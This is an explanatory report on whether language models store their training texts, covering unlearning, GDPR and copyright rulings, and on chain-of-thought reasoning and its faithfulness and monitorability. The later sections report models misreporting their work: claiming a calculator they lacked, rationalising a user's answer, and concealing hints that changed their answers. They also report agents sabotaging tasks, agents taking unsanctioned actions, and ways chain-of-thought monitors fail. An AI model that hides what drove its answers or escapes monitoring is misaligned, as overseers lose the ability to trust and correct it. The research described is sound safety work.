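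Most methods therefore use less computation. Some lower the probability of particular outputs, scramble the activations for a topic, or replace one answer with another. Others train the model to refuse, or add a filter around it that leaves the weights unchanged. All of these can stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address, but none guarantees that the weights no longer encode it. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back when someone rephrased the question, trained the model a little further, or stored its weights at lower precision. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most methods that adjust the weights as suppressing behaviour, and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

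Tests can hide the difference between a model that refuses to answer and one retrained without the text. If a test checks only whether the model still gives the old answer, a model that refuses every question on the subject gets a perfect score. A retrained model might still give the right answer if other texts contained the same fact. Someone who gets a newspaper article removed from the training data could find that the model can still tell the story from other reports.

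Removing a text's exact wording can also leave most of its influence in place. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on worked maths solutions without permission and must remove them. The model may stop reproducing those solutions and still be better at maths because of them. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, it may keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

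A regulator who orders a deletion should specify whether the company must stop the model from producing the text or remove the text's influence on the model, and ask for a test for whichever it orders. If the weights are public, even a successful removal covers only the new version, and people who downloaded the old one still have it.

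## Whether a model stores its training texts: regulators and courts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person's right to have something erased from a language model depends on whether the model's weights contain any personal data. In July 2024 the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded that they never do, largely because of how a model splits up text.

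### Mia Müller in pieces

The argument appears in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper (HmbBfDI is the authority's German abbreviation). Its example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen", or "Mia Müller has lied". A tokenizer splits this into eight tokens, beginning with "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". From there the argument goes:

1. A model handles tokens, not names or sentences.
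2. No token refers to anybody. The same "M" also turns up in "LLM", and the "ogen" from "gelogen" in "personenbezogen" ("personal").
3. Training turns texts into numerical relationships between tokens. "Mü" is more often followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). That is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller.
4. In law, personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the term to IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, all of which point to someone in particular.
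5. Tokens and the relationships between them point to nobody, so a model stores no personal data.
6. The rights of access, correction and erasure therefore can't reach the model. They apply only to what goes into the product and what comes out.

Two further conclusions mattered to companies. Data protection law would not apply to storing a language model on a server, and a company could lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken the law in training it.

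Steps 1 and 2 are true, but they don't support step 3. A phone book also consists of letters and digits that individually refer to nobody, but their order makes it full of personal data. In a language model, the weights determine the order of the tokens it produces.

The example of "Mü" and "ller" would apply to a transformer without layers, which can predict each token only from the one before it. With layers, the probability of "ller" depends on all the earlier text, so the weights can encode what follows a whole sentence about one person. Llama 3.1 70B could produce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening line, using tokens that are as meaningless on their own as "ller".

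HmbBfDI added that nobody can ever fully reconstruct the training data from a model. The paper rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores the original texts. Both points are correct, but someone who wants their address erased is concerned with whether that address can be recovered.

The conclusion may still be roughly right for most people, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a web page that appeared once in its training data, and most people are not mentioned on thousands of pages. But this depends on the person and the model, and the argument from tokens was supposed to hold for everyone.

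Step 4 and a fallback argument in the paper are purely legal. The Court of Justice counts only ways of identifying a person that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, and how transformers work can't settle how much effort is disproportionate. HmbBfDI argued that extracting training data takes expertise, requires the original data for comparison and may be a crime in Germany. It discounted a published attack that had cost about $200, because that sum covered the queries but not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Someone could accept that the weights encode Mia Müller's address and still find HmbBfDI's argument persuasive.

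The authority would probably not have found that models store no personal data if it had pictured a lossy archive instead of loose fragments. Its practical advice might have stayed much the same, because the argument about effort also supports it. The Danish authority had reached the same conclusion in 2023 without the fragment metaphor, by comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

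### "Absorbed" in the parameters

The Irish data protection authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The board replied on 17 December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It agreed with the Hamburg authority that models usually contain no separate records, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships, but it drew the opposite conclusion, that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters. The board said that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

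"Absorbed" is a metaphor too, but the board followed it with a test. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone will extract any person's data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the technology available. They must also consider direct access to the model, so a chatbot's output filter can't make the weights anonymous if anyone can download them and run them without it.

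The board says some models fail from the start, such as a model tuned to imitate one person's voice or any model designed to answer questions about people using personal data from its training.

A company has a lot to gain if its model counts as anonymous. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier violation doesn't make running it unlawful. If the model retains personal data, a company that deploys it has to check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully.

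The outcome depends on what people can get out of the model, so replacing "absorbed" with "compressed" or "dissolved" would not change it. Researchers can estimate these likelihoods, as they have for novels. The board did not say how low a likelihood must be to count as "insignificant", so a regulator still has to decide.

### How Hamburg gave up its position

In May 2025 a German consumer protection agency asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from training its Llama models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court heard from the Hamburg authority on 22 May because that authority supervises Meta locally. According to Pesch's *AI hot mess*, the authority abandoned its view of language models at the hearing and announced an urgent procedure against Meta.

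Pesch, a law professor, relies on two people who were in the room, one from the claimant's side and one independent observer. The official minutes cover six hours in three pages and record that the authority made a statement, but not its content. Pesch repeats the account in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI* and again cites two independent sources, but they are presumably the same people, so this isn't further confirmation.

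The authority's publications confirm that it changed its position, but they don't confirm the scene in court. On 27 May, after the court had ruled for Meta, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that its influence can't be removed. Although this sounds like a reversal, it doesn't strictly contradict the 2024 paper, because a text can influence the weights without being recoverable from them. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, is clearer, stating that the board's opinion replaces the 2024 paper, which had become known as the "Hamburg theses". Its chapter on the opinion doesn't mention the hearing or acknowledge an error about tokens.

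Using a new metaphor, the annual report also describes the theses as having distinguished the model, an "engine", from the AI system, the "vehicle" that uses the engine and deals with the outside world. This is a good way to separate a model from the product around it. But nobody expects to find personal details inside an engine, so the comparison still implies part of the old conclusion, without any argument for it. It also suggests that the engine is harmless on its own, although anyone with the weights and a little software can query a model directly. HmbBfDI now applies the board's opinion, but concentrates its checks on safeguards in the AI system.

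A different metaphor for the weights would probably not have changed the Cologne ruling. The court had to decide whether Meta could lawfully use people's posts for training, and the GDPR covers that use regardless of what the weights contain afterwards. Even the 2024 paper had accepted this. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, predicted in Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court* that the Court of Justice would eventually decide the dispute over Meta's training.

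### Thirty answers to a federal consultation

In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner opened a consultation on personal data in AI models, starting from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information word for word (BfDI, 2025). Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) presented the results for the commissioner's office in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. They evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. A sixth of all respondents said that a language model is always anonymous, a sixth that it never is, and two thirds that it depends on the context and the risk.

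At least seven months after the board's opinion, one public body still made the Hamburg argument that training splits the data into tokens, so the result is an abstract mathematical model that is always anonymous. Another treats language models as not anonymous because it considers the conditions for anonymity unrealistic in practice.

Industry groups preferred to say what a model is not. BVDW (2025), the digital industry's association, wrote that language models are not databases that store personal data in retrievable form. The German industry federation went further in an entry in the federal parliament's lobbying register. BDI's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025) states that the models are not classic databases and store no data. It is true that they are not classic databases, as the board had already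 accepted, but it doesn't follow that they store no data.

Respondents who disagreed about what the weights contain mostly agreed on what to do when someone demands access or deletion. About three quarters of the answers on that question favoured measures in the surrounding system, such as output filters, and only 4% considered machine unlearning usable. Bortnikov and Gosten report that filters and similar measures were described as treating symptoms. So a person who asks for erasure will probably get a filter, whichever metaphor the company believes. The metaphor matters more for models with public weights, because the developer can't impose a filter on other people's copies.

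The argument about storage also leaves out a harm that can occur whether or not the model stores its training texts. A chatbot can invent a criminal record for someone. Pesch argues that regulators have focused too much on extraction and too little on invented claims like this, which conflict with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright courts face a similar question about whether models store texts, rather than information about people. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the chorus of a given song was. They used GPT-4 directly and custom versions of GPT-4o whose instructions described them as experts who knew all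 lyrics.

The model's answers were short. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, by a copyright scholar, counts 25 consecutive words from one song, just over 70 from another and as few as 15 from others, with some invented text. Several of these are shorter than the 37 or so words that researchers usually require. But GEMA gave the model little more than a title, not the preceding passage, so a match by luck is less likely.

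According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The Regional Court of Munich I rejected this argument on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes of its published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), a memorised text is a copy because the model fixes it physically and people can make it perceptible again. Nobody has to identify a separate record of the text. Breaking a work up into parameters still fixes it, as long as those parameters are in the model.

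The court largely understood how the software works. Its statement of facts covers tokens, vectors, softmax and random sampling, and explains that a model may reproduce a text because the sequence was frequent in training and therefore seems statistically plausible. It repeats the popular misreading that attention weights reflect the relative importance of each part of the input, but the ruling doesn't depend on that.

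EU copyright law also has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to compiling the training data but not to copies that end up in the model.

If the court had accepted OpenAI's picture, it would have had to drop the part of the order about copies inside the models. The part about ChatGPT's answers could have stayed, because a reproduced lyric infringes however the software produced it. OpenAI can comply with a ban on outputs by adding a filter, and TechnoLlama found that ChatGPT already refused to give one of the lyrics. A filter doesn't remove a copy from the weights, so OpenAI would need a licence or a different model to comply with the ban on copies.

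### Photographs in London

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It also dropped its claim about copies in the output, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. That left a narrow copyright claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing or distributing.

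Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copying, not that the weights contained its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an infringing copy, but held that it must actually be a copy. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights were the product of patterns learned in training and had never stored Getty's works.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v Suno |
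|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Munich, November 2025 | London, November 2025 | Munich, July 2026 |
| Type of model | Transformer for text | Diffusion model for images | Transformer and diffusion model for music |
| Evidence that the model kept the works | Lyrics in answers to simple questions | None; Getty did not claim that it had | Recordings resembling the songs, from prompts with the lyrics |
| Question about the weights | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in its models? | Is the model an infringing copy? | Did Suno reproduce the songs in its model? |
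| Outcome on that question | Yes | No | Yes |

The rulings differ mostly because the evidence differed. The Munich court saw lyrics in the model's outputs and inferred that the model must contain them. The London court had no such outputs, and the claimant, Getty, accepted that the weights held no copies. Calling the model a "compressed archive" would not have helped Getty without an output that reproduced one of its photographs.

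Differences in the law explain some of the remaining disagreement between the two rulings. The German court asked whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in any form, while the British court had to apply rules written for importing and dealing in copies to a model. If Getty had proved that Stable Diffusion could regenerate particular photographs, the British judge would have had to decide whether weights that can do this are a copy, and she might well have agreed with the German court.

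The type of model seems to matter least. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, so diffusion models can memorise too. However, the researchers found only about a hundred and looked mainly at images that appeared many times in the training data.

On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) reached a similar conclusion in GEMA's second Munich case, against Suno, a music generator that combines a transformer with a diffusion model. Suno's software had cut recordings into fragments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discarded detail. Although no fragment is a song, just as "ller" is not a person, the court ordered Suno to stop reproducing six works in Germany by storing them "in the form of parameters or other data structures". It also barred Suno from copying them in the United States for training.

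The evidence was less direct than in the OpenAI case. GEMA had typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, so only the music in the outputs could show what the model had stored. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and by its own account chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. A melody that appears once in 176 attempts is weaker evidence of memorisation than one that appears every time, although a long, distinctive melody is unlikely to appear by chance even in that many attempts.

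The law is still unsettled. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Munich in early December 2025 (MME, 2026). Förster (2026) listed the appeal as still pending in April and found German scholars divided. One called the ruling on copies in the model convincing at its core, while another objected that parameters don't represent any particular work. That is true of any single parameter, but the court was considering what all of them together can reproduce. In London, the High Court gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Munich court had declined to refer its questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but Meese notes that it pointed to a Hungarian case already there, C-250/25, which raises some of them.

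### "The model learns as a student learns"

In American cases, the more influential comparison has been with a student. It suggests that a model learns skills and ideas from its training texts, keeps no significant copy of them, and owes their authors nothing for having learned. The first two claims are about how models work, but the third is a legal claim that would need an argument even if models learned exactly as students do.

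Judge William Alsup compared models to human learners in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case three authors brought over the training of Claude. On 23 June 2025 he ruled that the training was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The plaintiffs had warned of a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works. He also compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer.

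For the purposes of the ruling, Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' works almost word for word and kept compressed copies, as the authors claimed. He gave more weight to the fact that the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. The storage metaphor, on which half of the Munich order depended, therefore made no difference here. However, Alsup held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

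Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district rejected the comparison in his ruling on *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about Llama. He wrote that teaching children to write is nothing like creating a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. This criticism doesn't depend on how a transformer works. Even if a model learned exactly as a child does, it could still write far more books than the child, and American courts have to consider the effect on the market.

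Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence that Llama harmed sales of their books. The experts also could not get the model to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of those books. This fits the later measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost nothing of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but most of the first *Harry Potter* book. The claimant for a different book could have brought very different evidence against the same model.

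Rejecting the student metaphor changed the reasoning in *Kadrey* but not the result. The metaphor may have mattered more in *Bartz*, because the comparison to schoolchildren was Alsup's main answer to the argument about competing works. Without it, he would have had to ask, as Chhabria did, what the authors could prove about their market, and they might have lost on that question too.

The US Copyright Office had also criticised the comparison, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training released in May 2025. People retain imperfect impressions of what they read, the Office argued, whereas training begins with perfect copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly. It added that being a student is no general defence, since fair use wouldn't allow someone to copy a whole library for their own education. It also said that weights may count as a copy if the model has memorised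 a substantial amount of protected expression from the work, a position close to the one the Munich court later adopted.

Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* tested what happens when a chatbot reproduces long passages of its training texts for users. The New York Times made this central to its suit against OpenAI in December 2023, attaching a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced text from its articles. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had manipulated the model into doing so. When the Munich court faced a similar objection, it considered how simple the prompts were. Comparing a model to a student can't answer that question, because it depends on evidence about the prompts.

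### "No copy in the model"

Google assured the Copyright Office in 2023, without qualification, that the model contains no copy of the training data. That is correct if "copy" means a file, but readers are likely to infer that nobody can get the texts back out. Researchers had already extracted training text from GPT-2 by 2021, and in 2025 Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a novel from Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because that model came later, the result can't show what Google's models contained in 2023, but it does show that the assurance is unreliable as a general description of how language models work.

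Google could have written a more accurate sentence of the same length: "The model contains no files, but it can reproduce some of the texts." The Office would then have known to ask which texts the model can reproduce, how much of them, and from what prompts. Google's wording doesn't seem to have settled the question, since the Office's 2025 report left open the possibility that the weights contain copies.

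## Thinking: written reasoning and hidden computation

Many chatbots display the word "Thinking" for a few seconds before they answer. During that time, the model is writing text that the user may never see. But people also use the word for the computation behind a single token, or for conscious thought. They often use evidence about one of these in arguments about another.

| Sense of "thinking" | Typical claims | Evidence that bears on them |
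|---|---|---|
| Inner computation, in one pass through the layers | "Nobody understands how models think" | Experiments on activations |
| Written reasoning, or chain of thought: text the model writes before its final answer | "It thought for 30 seconds"; "developers can read its thoughts" | The text, and tests of how the answer depends on it |
| Conscious thought | "There's somebody in there"; "it's a machine, so it can't really think" | No agreed test |

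The experiments in this section concern only inner computation and written reasoning. Their results would be the same whether or not any experience accompanied the computation, so they leave open the question of conscious thought. Most regulators can leave it open too, because the answer doesn't affect questions such as whether a bank's model used an applicant's postcode.

### Two steps in one pass

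Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. The experiment that changed its answer to "Sacramento" showed that it reaches "Austin" partly through an internal step representing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model named other state capitals when they suppressed its features for Dallas, and gave words that weren't capitals when they suppressed those for "capital".

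The map of the computation also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step recall with a shortcut. The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another.

### Why writing out the steps adds computation

Information in a standard transformer moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 10 at the current position can use what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, but not what layer 30 produced there. If the model has to answer immediately, its longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, has one step per layer, or 34 steps in Gemma-3-4B.

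Writing tokens gets around this limit, because the software picks each token from the top layer's output and feeds it back in at the bottom. If Gemma writes 100 tokens before its answer, the longest chain grows from 34 layers to 101 × 34 = 3,434. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written steps as a form of working memory.

A ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 4 and 1, and finally 1 and 2. A model that answers at once has to compute the ball's final position in one pass, while a model that writes out its reasoning can record the position after each swap (3, 3, 4, 1, 2). It can work out each new position from only the previous position and the next swap, however many swaps there are.

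Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much written reasoning steps can add to what a transformer can compute. The amount depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Steps written | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Can't track the five cups correctly through lists of every length |
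| About log n | About 10 | Hardly more; still can't always tell whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets |
| About n | About 1,000 | Can track the cups, or any other process with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Can tell whether the route exists |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n |

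The "can't" entries depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. A more recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reaches the same general conclusions and adds that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any computer program.

We can infer little about any particular product from these theorems. They cover what some setting of the weights could compute, not what training produces, and the positive results use an idealised form of attention. The negative results concern inputs of unlimited length. A model with 34 layers could still handle a very long list of swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A million written steps would also take far too much computation for most purposes, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge for long chains in general. But the theorems do refute the idea that written reasoning is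 only for show, because it can let the same weights solve problems that they couldn't solve in one pass.

The newest models may not have a fixed limit of this kind. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that runs some of the network's layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI researchers objected that the original report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited how far the design went. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. If the report is right, the model can take more steps between written tokens, and fewer of those steps have to appear in the text.

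### How far models get without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what models can do without written reasoning. They estimated how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate falls to half, and found that this length had doubled roughly every year, with GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026. This estimate is uncertain because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate for short answers was 2.5 hours. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 is much clearer than its exact time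 horizon.

The same researchers also tried adding irrelevant text. When they put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem, Astra's score rose from 77% to about 90%. Astra hadn't written the numbers, so they couldn't feed its results back into the lower layers. They only gave it more positions at which to compute in parallel. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore not depend on what the words mean.

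These results also make a paper from Apple outdated, though people still cite it when arguing about whether models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on puzzles that get harder as the number of disks or checkers grows. Models without written reasoning matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on the middle ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could output.

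Both papers are about models from early 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 70% of a set of Tower of London puzzles, which are closely related to Apple's disk puzzle, without writing any reasoning, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Apple's zeros show how the early 2025 models did on that test and shouldn't be used to judge what current models can do.

### "I carried the 1"

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes. On one route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

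When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which was to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The map of the model's computation showed the parallel routes instead. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method.

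Other models may well add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that language models in general add by estimating the size of the sum and looking up its last digit, but neither that method nor the helix method is the one taught in school.

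Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. Reasoning written before an answer can, and Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases of that kind:

- Claude needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote out the steps, and the map showed it computing the square root of 64. The written account was faithful.
- Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The map showed no sign of a calculation, only a guess, but the method can miss things.
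- Claude needed the same cosine as a step in a longer problem, and the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to fit it.

In the last case, the model started from the user's result, 4, and wrote a calculation that leads to it. Someone checking the calculation might take it as independent confirmation of that result.

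### Models that use a hint and don't mention it

Tracing works only on some prompts, so most studies of faithfulness use a simpler test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches its answer to that option, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

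Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a marker that always appeared next to the right option in earlier examples. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

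Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or 29% of the runs that included a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from about 40% to 90%, and training and model family explained the variation better than size did.

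In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a similar test to compare models with and without training in reasoning.

| Study | Model | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
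| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 include both 39% and 59%, so such figures depend heavily on the hints and on who judges the text. Young scored the same cases in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 points apart. The 75% in the Anthropic study applies only to cases where a planted hint had changed the answer of one model, which Anthropic has since replaced, so "Models hide their real reasons 75% of the time" misreads the study.

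The kind of hint also matters. In Young's study, models were least likely to admit that they had followed an answer attributed to them earlier in the conversation (36%) or one suggested by the user (54%), which is a common kind of hint in everyday chatbot use.

Users also see less than the researchers did. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. The search isn't enough to establish this, because final answers are usually shorter and leave out a good deal anyway. Still, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

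Planted hints are artificial and may produce more unfaithful reasoning than ordinary use does. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints, though less in reasoning models.

### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop describing these tokens as thinking or traces of reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, they argue that the tokens help the model reach an answer but may not mean what a reader would take them to mean.

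Their best evidence comes from small transformers they trained on mazes, together with the steps a standard search program had taken to solve them. Because the program's steps follow strict rules, the researchers could check every step the models wrote. Some models found the right path after writing invalid steps, and valid steps didn't guarantee the right path. The researchers then trained new models with the steps swapped between mazes, so each maze came with the steps for a different one. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the researchers mixed correct and swapped steps.

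The number of tokens was also a poor measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long working for a grid with no walls, where the path is obvious. If large models behave similarly, a user who reads "it thought for 30 seconds" learns how much text the model wrote but not much about how hard the problem was.

Kambhampati and colleagues also worry about trust. They report an experiment in which people judged answers they couldn't check. Showing them the written reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers recommend checking the answer itself.

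### Why readable reasoning is still useful evidence

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue that written reasoning can be useful to monitor even if it is an incomplete account. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the longest chains of computation have to pass through the written text. If a task needs such a chain and the text is in ordinary language, someone who reads it may notice what the model is about to do. The researchers call this opportunity fragile because new training methods or designs could remove it.

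*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments in which this held for sufficiently difficult tasks. But reasoning can pass through the text without being legible there. The maze models also needed their tokens, yet those tokens described the wrong maze. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where the model needed the written steps to reach its answer, but the steps left out what a reader was looking for.

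Researchers can measure how much it helps to read a model's written reasoning. In the September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra reviewed records of AI agents at work, some of which were sabotaging their task. With false alarms held at 1.5%, Astra detected 54% of the sabotage from the agents' actions alone and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. GPT-5.5 did almost the same. The gap could be smaller in real use, but evidence that nearly doubled detection in tests is clearly worth having.

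The two camps are mostly discussing different uses of the text. Plausible reasoning is no reason to believe an answer, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue. But Korbak and colleagues are right that overseers have good reason to investigate when a model writes out a plan to delete the logs. Reasoning with no sign of trouble is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the hint studies show how often models leave out something that changed their answer. "Reading the model's thoughts" fits neither position well, since it suggests that the reader has seen everything.

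Developers can also make the text more or less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) say that a model learns to write reasoning that helps it produce good outputs, so the reasoning won't necessarily contain what an overseer needs. They trained an open OpenAI model to write shorter reasoning, which saves money. On a set of science questions, the reasoning's average score for completeness and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained the model to write reasoning that made its output easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

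### Safety measures that depend on written reasoning

Developers already rely on written reasoning to oversee their models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls keeping the chain of thought monitorable a core goal of its research programme. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said its monitoring of written reasoning would likely have caught them. The monitoring wasn't running at the time, so this claim is only a prediction.

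Outside evaluators rely on the text too. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, several developers gave the evaluation group METR access to the raw reasoning of their internal models. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead, and a summary can leave out a remark that an evaluator would want to see.

Davies and Bearman, who studied the question for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, break the reliance down into five conditions:

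1. The model writes its reasoning out and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation.
4. Whoever or whatever monitors it catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions.

They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported on all five, although each of the five had been covered by at least one. The disclosures are voluntary, the tests are mostly private, and the companies define terms such as legibility differently, so outsiders can't use the disclosures to tell which company's models have the most trustworthy reasoning.

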